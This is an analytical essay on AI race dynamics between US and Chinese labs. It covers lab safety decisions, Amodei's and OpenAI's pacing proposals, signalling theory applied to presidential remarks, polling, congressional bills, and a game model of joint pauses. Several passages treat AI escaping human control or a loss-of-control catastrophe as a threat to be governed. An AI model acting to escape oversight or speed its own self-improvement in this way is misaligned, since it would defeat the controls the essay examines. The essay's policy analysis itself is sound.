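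The removal hurt the model's performance more than those figures may suggest, because it doubled the failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. It also hurts companies that use AI to defend their systems, since they need many of the same skills as attackers. But Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so it cannot monitor or cut off everyone who runs the model. Leaving dangerous material out of training is one of the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public, although a determined user could train some of the skill back in.

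Moonshot's decision did not slow its progress much. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led open-weight models on Raschka's measure. The decision is a counterexample to the claim that Chinese labs will make no sacrifice for safety, but it is not evidence that they would accept a slower pace.

### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei's essay of 30 November includes an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

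- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside organisations would test models and could block both their release and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law would have to host them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
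- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a given capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

These go well beyond what Amodei had proposed earlier in the year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted outside testers to check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model's release. He thought stronger measures might become necessary but didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

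The most important addition in the November plan is the power to block internal training. Under the earlier plan, a lab with an unsafe model might have lost the revenue from selling it but could have kept using it to build a stronger one. The new plan could stop that internal work too. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law alone to exempt companies from liability.

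Anthropic took some steps towards these principles without waiting for a law. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It also restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build stronger ones, except for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and does not present them as permanent commitments.

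The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. According to The Straits Times, the difference is a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep pace with competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI took six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would gain about 12 to 18 months.

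Both calculations probably overstate the delay, because a lab keeps working during the wait. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Even if Anthropic used no AI for 14 days, it would lose only about seven days of progress, and it can still use its older models. Similarly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by at most 30 to 45 days. The loss would be larger if AI did more of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a lab that stopped using it for 14 days would lose almost 13 days of progress.

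Besides objecting to the length of the wait, Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He reads Amodei as unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Amodei could reply that a lab that gives up its position also gives up its influence over the others. Their disagreement depends partly on whether one lab's restraint makes much difference. In Gan's model, it greatly reduces the danger, but the lab gives up nearly all of the prize. Other critics want an international deal before any American lab slows down.

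*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House might not welcome one.

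### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

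The proposal is close to Amodei's fifth principle but less developed. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. TechCrunch noted that they also left out any role for government.

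OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

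Pachocki also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the improvement that comes from teaching models to reason. This could be a serious problem for a limit on perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that closed models would behave this way, especially if the limit led labs to put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

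Labs would also have to agree on a common limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Until labs agree, one that keeps to a limit on its own bears the commercial cost.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

The companies' own explanations suggest that they lose more from most individual delays because they compete with other American labs. The companies mention China more when they discuss a complete stop or national policy.

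| Decision | Competition cited | Likely difference if China were not competing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Any other frontier developer | Little, because an American lab could also trigger it |
| Anthropic's lead condition | No country named in the quoted passage | Little, because American labs are close together |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon | None, since it concerned how the military would use AI | Perhaps less military pressure |
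| OpenAI's training pause | Competitors in general | Little, because accidents prompted it |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | American labs, with China further behind | Perhaps a longer delay, though American rivals would still limit it |
| Amodei's rejection of a complete stop | Authoritarian states | A weaker case against stopping |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material | None, since its stated purpose was to limit misuse | Not applicable |

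Even without competition from China, Amodei would have reasons to reject a complete stop, because he believes that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. But an American law could then slow all the leading labs without helping a foreign competitor, and his case for export controls would mostly disappear. Chinese competition therefore seems to affect how long American labs could slow down together more than whether one lab delays a model by six weeks.

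The two kinds of rivalry overlap. Chinese open-weight models can threaten America's lead and also take customers from American labs, especially when they cost much less to run. Companies may also choose which competitor to mention based on their audience, because an appeal to beat China is more likely to win over Congress than an appeal to protect a company's market share.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years and that competition might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He may overstate the companies' influence on what politicians decided, but he identifies a cost that American law could reduce without China's agreement. If a law required every American lab to wait 60 days, Anthropic could wait that long without losing ground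 to OpenAI or Google. The only remaining objection based on competition would be about foreign labs.

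## What leaders' statements are evidence of

A lab considering delaying a model has to guess how Washington would react, and the president's public remarks are among its few clues. Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". This could be evidence of what he believes, what his government will do, what labs expect the government to punish, or whether the United States and China are in a race at all, but it is much better evidence for some of these than for others.

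### Four questions about one remark

Trump was watching golf at his resort in Ireland when a reporter asked him about slowing or regulating the AI industry. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", and he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

That last phrase is probably better evidence of his beliefs than the famous one. Someone who thinks a catastrophe won't happen is in a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt, and would want to race even if China were certain to stop. "Whoever wins AI wins" is harder to take literally. A president who thought second place was worth nothing would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, as Trump had agreed to do nine months earlier.

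The remark was a mixed guide to what the government would do. Trump signed the Accord 16 days later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's approach by then as, in effect, approving advanced models before release. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the remark that Washington would leave labs alone. But, as the remark suggested, the administration has not proposed a speed limit.

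Labs' expectations are different because the remark can create them, even if labs don't know whether Trump meant it. Officials who award contracts may treat his words as guidance, and a cautious lawyer would plan for that. Still, the remark shows only what labs heard. Their later actions are better evidence of what they feared. OpenAI held back a model 15 days after the remark, and Anthropic postponed training in November. Fear of punishment did not prevent these delays, though it may have prevented longer ones that labs considered and dropped, which outsiders would have no record of.

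Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is weakest as evidence that a race exists. He sees classified intelligence and may know things about Chinese labs that the public doesn't, but the remark is about the value of winning, and he could make it whatever China was doing. Chip purchases, data centres and training runs are much better evidence of what China is doing.

### Why talk can be cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Such a statement can still be informative. If two friends want to meet and one says "the north entrance", the other should believe it, because neither gains from a lie. Cheap talk becomes harder to trust when the speaker and listener want different things.

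In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a difference in interests limits what a speaker can credibly communicate. Their model can represent a president who knows more than Congress about what a slowdown would cost the country. The cost is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The president sends a message, and Congress then picks a speed for AI development. Congress wants the speed to match the cost, while the president wants it to exceed the cost by a fixed amount, b.

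Exact reports cannot work. If Congress believed them, the president would overstate the cost by b to get the speed he wanted, and Congress would learn to ignore the figure. A vaguer pair of messages, "low" and "high", can survive. Suppose he says "low" when the cost is below some boundary, a, and "high" when it is above. Congress responds with the middle of the range, so "low" produces a speed of a/2 and "high" a speed of (a + 1)/2. A president whose true cost is exactly a must find the two equally good, which means that the speed he wants, a + b, lies halfway between them:

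a + b = (2a + 1)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Congress then learns from "high" only that the cost is between 0.3 and 1, and raises its best estimate from 0.5 to 0.65. If b is 0.2, the boundary falls to 0.1 and the estimate rises only to 0.55. Once b reaches 0.25, no message is informative, because the president would say "high" whatever he knew.

Trump has openly favoured speed since at least May, so listeners should assume that b is large. They would learn much more if he said the country could safely slow down, since a president who favours speed has little reason to exaggerate how safe that would be.

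The remark also had several audiences, including Xi, who was due at the White House 11 days later. A president who had ruled out any slowdown would say that the United States was happy to race, but so might one who hoped to negotiate a joint slowdown, because looking eager to stop would weaken his bargaining position. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a threat to race can support restraint, but only alongside a promise to hold back if the rival does. Trump made no such promise in Ireland, though he may have been saving it for the meeting.

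### When words cost something

A costly signal is one whose consequences would deter a leader who did not mean it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon explained how public statements can become costly signals. If a leader publicly threatens another country and then backs down, voters at home may punish the leader for weakness or broken promises. Fearon called this penalty an audience cost. The foreign government can take the threat more seriously because it knows the leader risks this penalty.

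In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie their hands by making a public commitment, which hurts them only if they later abandon it. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but that this creates a greater risk of war.

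Trump's remark committed him to very little. He named no policy that he would refuse to sign and gave no date by which anyone could check. It is also unclear who would punish him for reversing his position. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September in which 64% of adults, and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly. Most of the people who said so would presumably welcome it if he changed his mind about slowing down. A narrower audience might still punish him, such as investors, party donors or China hawks in Congress.

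The coming midterm elections make the remark harder to interpret. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. A remark aimed at those voters would carry little political risk for Trump and would even benefit him. But it may have lost him support elsewhere. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters two to three days after the remark, found that 76% put safety first in AI and 12% put innovation first. Among Republicans, the split was 73% to 18%. Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, listed AI, the Iran war and tariffs as issues on which Trump was at odds with voters.

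If Trump knew that his position was unpopular and took it anyway, the remark is somewhat better evidence that he believes it. But it was not obvious at the time that the position would hurt him politically. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the only favorable result for the party in a New York Times/Siena poll.

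Actions that impose a definite loss on whoever takes them, which Fearon calls sinking costs, are more reliable signals than leaders' statements. Examples include export controls, Beijing's pressure on labs to use domestic chips, and a lab's decision to postpone pre-training.

### How far one remark should move a belief

Under Bayes' rule, how much a statement should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the statement would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false. The probabilities here are illustrative and do not come from data.

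Suppose a lab thinks there is an even chance that the president is set on blocking restraint and an even chance that he is open to it. It thinks he would say "whoever wins AI wins" with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. After hearing the remark, the lab should put the chance that he is set on blocking restraint at:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 = 54%

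The remark changes the lab's estimate by only four percentage points because the lab expected to hear something similar either way. Other events could change the estimate much more.

| What the president does | Probability if set on blocking restraint | Probability if open to restraint | Chance that he is set on blocking it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "whoever wins AI wins" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
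| Says that the country can afford to slow down | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Vetoes a speed limit that Congress has passed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Signs a voluntary safety agreement without a speed limit | 0.70 | 0.90 | 44% |

A president repeats a slogan for the same reasons he first used it, so the fifth use adds almost no evidence. Five independent remarks of this kind, by contrast, would raise the chance to 70%.

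The result depends mostly on the 0.80 probability that an open-minded president would talk this way. A lab that put this probability at 30% should move from 50% to 76%. There is some reason to prefer 80%, because people who support some caution often talk about staying ahead of China too, as Bessent and Amodei have.

### The missile gap

American politicians have been badly wrong about a rival's lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had developed as an intercontinental missile. American intelligence agencies soon predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of a "missile gap" in a speech in August 1958 and campaigned on it for president in 1960.

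President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding large missile forces. This was his best evidence, but he could not use it in public because he did not want to reveal the flights. The planes had also covered too little territory to settle the question.

After Kennedy won the election, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The White House distanced itself from the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and expand capacity to build Minuteman missiles. That September, using better satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that the Soviet Union had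 four missiles, even that estimate was too high.

Talk of a missile gap was therefore almost worthless as evidence about Soviet missiles. It was a much better guide to what the United States would do, since both parties came to support a rapid build-up. How well it reflected a speaker's beliefs depended on who was speaking. The Air Force seems to have been sincere, though it also wanted more missiles, while Kennedy was running for president and had a reason to claim a gap whether or not he believed in one.

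None of this proves that the speeches caused the build-up. Sputnik frightened people regardless of what politicians said, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and the armed services lobbied for new weapons. McNamara also doubted the gap before Kennedy made his request to Congress, so the administration must have had other reasons for wanting more missiles, or have found the claim of a gap too useful to drop.

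A similar misperception may exist today. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that American adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in developing AI as to say that the United States was, although many were unsure. Most measurements put American models two to eight months ahead. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading, so he is unlikely to have caused this misperception. But a politician who did claim an AI gap would find many Americans ready to believe it.

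### What voters say about speed and about China

Polls measure political room without relying on what leaders say. Majorities of Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before the September remarks. The share was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 71% in a YouGov poll in early May. AP-NORC's 64% in late September suggests that neither the company heads' warnings nor Trump's answer changed the share much.

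The parties may have moved apart, however. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. The wider gap could reflect Republican voters taking their cue from the president, but it could also reflect an election campaign in which AI had become an issue. The two pollsters also used different panels and questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

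Most people don't prioritize competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. In Pew's June survey, 43% thought it highly important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* places more emphasis on the public's wish to stay ahead. These findings are compatible, since people can want the United States to lead without making that their top priority.

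Support for caution depends on how pollsters describe the price:

- Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.
- Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.
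- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a September poll by Politico in which respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. This was despite 63% of them seeing a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

Voters seem more comfortable with "careful development" and "stricter rules" than with "slowing down and falling behind", although a strict enough rule would have the same effect. A politician who wanted to limit the speed of AI development would find it easier if the debate stayed on safety than if an opponent could make it about losing to China.

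Voters seemed unlikely to punish candidates for caution on AI in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on the day of the Accord, found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But poll respondents, like leaders, can state a preference without having to act on it. The result doesn't show that people would change their vote over AI, and a lab has more reason to worry about an angry president than about public opinion.

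### Experiments on race messages

Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning people to hear different arguments. The most relevant experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all 2,000 respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three read a short news article:

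- A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The official's message, which is closest to what Trump said in September, did little to change either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's similar warning had surprisingly little effect, so the messenger or the exact wording may have mattered, or the Musk result may have been partly due to chance.

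This is some evidence that race talk from officials does not easily change public opinion. But the experiment would often have missed an effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, because each group had only about 500 people, roughly 13% of whom gave no opinion. *Appendix C* to the report shows that this share was about the same in every group, so the missing answers probably did not distort the comparison. A bigger problem is that even the comparison group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an official's argument to that idea, not the effect of the idea itself. The questions were also about military spending, and people answered them years before ChatGPT was available.

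America's New Majority Project, a polling group, found a larger shift by asking the same people twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% wanted development to go as quickly as possible and 50% wanted limits. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the argument and how much came from respondents giving the answer the pollster seemed to want. If the whole shift was real, the China argument moved about one person in seven, and more people still favored limits than rapid development.

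Race messages can affect people in China too. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers reminded Chinese internet users of AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. Privacy is a separate issue from the pace of AI, but here a reminder of rivalry weakened one form of caution.

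*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which respondents compared policies with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. The result for China pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The experiment did not vary what respondents heard about a rival, so the results don't show whether talk of an AI race would change these preferences.

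### What Congress was willing to propose

Proposals in Congress are another indication of how much restraint is politically possible. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The act would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

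Members of Congress kept pressing for AI legislation after Trump's September remark. A bipartisan Senate bill was already gaining support three days before it (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). On the day of the remark, Democratic senator Adam Schiff called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Two days later, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

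By early December members had put forward three proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Limit on the pace of development | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | None described | Obernolte not formally on the new bill |
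| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release | None described | None |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, and safety standards that models must meet | The regulator could cap how fast capabilities or research inputs grow | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act is the most important of these for the pace of AI. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill that directly addresses pacing and self-improvement, and say it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. In September, the Accord had no limit on speed. By 19 November, Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had put her name to an outline of the new bill, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which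 Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift" from what had been politically acceptable.

The proposals show that members of Congress could call for binding limits ten weeks after the president dismissed the idea. They are weaker evidence that such limits could become law. Introducing a bill carries fairly little political risk, and a draft with one Republican backer commits almost nobody. Voting is riskier, because opponents can use a member's votes in the next campaign. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Even with Democrats in control of Congress from January, a presidential veto would be very hard to overturn. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force.

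Republican support for the FRONTIER Act also appears to have weakened between July and December. Pressure from the White House could explain this, but so could the decision to stop overriding state laws, since overriding them had been part of the original bill's appeal to Republicans.

### How to isolate the effect of a statement

No causal study has examined whether a leader's talk of an AI race makes developers less willing to hold back or legislators less willing to limit them. The timing of events cannot settle the question, because Chinese progress might both lead a president to talk about winning and make labs reluctant to slow down. The talk and the reluctance would then rise and fall together even if the talk had no effect.

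A survey experiment could separate the effect of the rivalry from the effect of leaders' statements by varying the two independently. Researchers would tell half the respondents that the best Chinese models are two months behind American ones and the other half that they are eight months behind, both of which are real estimates. Within each half, they would randomly show people Trump's line about winning, his line about guardrails, or an unrelated remark. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law making labs wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and whether they would vote against a politician who backed it. Any difference between people who read the same estimate but different remarks would be the effect of the statement.

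Researchers would need about 1,570 people for each remark, or 4,700 in total, to detect a drop in support from 50% to 45% four times out of five. They would need roughly four times as many to find out whether the statement matters more when China is close behind.

The public does not decide when to release a model, so researchers would also need to question lab staff and congressional aides. They could ask them every week how likely the government would be to punish a lab, for example by cancelling a contract, if the lab delayed a model by six weeks or six months. The next time a president made an unscheduled remark about the race, researchers would compare answers from the days just before and just after it. China's capabilities barely change in two days, so a sudden jump in the estimates would probably come from the remark, provided nothing else had happened. The September remark would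 not have met that condition, because Amodei had published his essay the day before.

Measuring restraint itself is even harder. Too few labs train frontier models for statistical analysis, so researchers would have to study how particular decisions were made. Board minutes and internal messages could show whether anyone cited the president's words to argue against a delay, and whether that argument changed the plan.

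## When both countries would hold back

How much a country loses strategically by holding back also depends on what its rival does. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would stay the same. A government that feared AI might accept such a slowdown, or even a halt, if it expected the other government to do the same.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how much two governments would have to fear losing control of superintelligence for pausing to be in their own interests. Each country chooses to race or to pause. A country that gets superintelligence first, and safely, receives 1. A country that comes second to a safe winner receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, second place is as good as first, and if W is 1, second place is worth nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries receive −C.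 C can be greater than 1, because a government may fear a catastrophe much more than it values a victory.

If a country that paused wins, it never loses control because it takes full precautions, while a country that raced and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In the paper's main example, racing against a pausing rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 4.5, so if the two start level, the one that races wins 82% of the time.

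Suppose the countries are level, second place is worth nothing (W = 1), and C is 3. A racer's victory is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 to the racer and −0.15 × 3 = −0.45 to its rival.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.50.
- If one races alone, it gets 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.45, or about −0.03.
- A country that pauses alone gets 0.18 × 1 − 0.82 × 0.45, or about −0.19.

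This is a stag hunt, in which a country does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause too. With other values of C, the contest is a different game.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause or both race |
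| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

With the paper's main numbers, a country will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ 5.18 × W × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. For level countries and W = 1, the threshold is 1.59. To pause even while the rival races, a country needs C to be at least 19.7 × W × q − 1, or 8.86 in the same case.

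A joint pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller. If second place is worth half as much as first, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.59 to 0.29. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also makes a pause easier, because a temporary increase in speed is less likely to decide who wins. Doubling the paper's measure of that uncertainty lowers the threshold to 0.76.

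A lead has opposite effects on the two countries. The table gives the lowest value of C at which each would pause when W = 1.

| Chance that the country ahead wins on equal terms | Country ahead joins a pause | Country behind joins a pause | Country ahead pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 2.88 | 3.93 |
| 90% | Any | 3.66 | 0.97 |

The leading country has little to gain from racing, but a pause would keep the trailing country in second place. In the last row, if C is 2, the leading country pauses whatever its rival does, and the trailing country races to overtake it. This conflicts with Anthropic's view that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. If the model is right, a larger American lead makes Washington more willing to pause but Beijing less willing.

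A joint pause looks somewhat better in the model than it would be in practice, because one country still wins the full prize afterwards, with nothing lost to the delay. A real moratorium could postpone the benefits of AI for years. With C at 3, a joint pause could lose about a third of its value before racing alone became more attractive, so the result doesn't depend on the delay being harmless. But the result could fail to hold if the pause were very long or governments were impatient.

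In the model, both governments would pause if their leaders believed superintelligence was dangerous enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that this perceived danger is rising, and cites expert warnings, polls, President Biden's order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Some of this evidence is out of date, since Trump has revoked Biden's order and dismissed warnings of catastrophe. Xi has talked more about keeping AI under human control, but he has not said how bad he thinks losing control would be. There is little sign yet that either leader believes the danger is great enough to justify a pause.

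### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Two papers from 2025 argue that governments would choose restraint if they understood what a race involved. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman say that racing to superintelligence greatly increases the danger of a great-power war and a loss of control. In effect, they see the contest as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would get a decisive advantage. They also warn that a race would bring military AI sooner and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

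In the terms of the May model, Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that C is high, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that W may be low. Either would make a joint pause easier to sustain. The two arguments are in some tension, because a country has the most reason to attack a rival that is about to win something decisive. If winning brings little, the danger of war should be smaller.

Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments could still go to war over an advantage that does not exist. Some analysts fear that AI could remove a country's ability to retaliate by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or intercepting its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, but a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might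 still strike first in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its chances in a war.

The best reply to all three papers is that they mostly compare a race with mutual restraint, while a government that cannot rely on its rival has to compare a race with restraining itself alone. In the example with C at 3, both countries would be much better off if they both stopped, but a country whose rival races gets −0.03 by racing and −0.19 by pausing. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a practical version of this reply. It pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

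Alibaba's plans are evidence about one company, and the Chinese government's intentions are much less clear. The reply also gets weaker as the danger rises. With C at 10, pausing alone is slightly better than racing against a rival that races, because the country that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. Even when the reply is correct, it is no reason for a government to avoid negotiations, because a country in a stag hunt should want very much to find out whether its rival would stop.

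### What inspectors would have to check

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied Gan's numbers for the three labs, has proposed an agreement called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, summarises the checks. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and labs would have to train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

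To count a country's chips, inspectors would have to account for every large batch it makes, imports or smuggles. They could compare factory and sales records with what they found in data centres, but smuggling could leave large gaps in those records. China's domestic production also makes the job harder, since Beijing would have to open its factories to inspection.

Large data centres are probably the easiest part to monitor, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity, which satellites and power records can reveal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's frontier work as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

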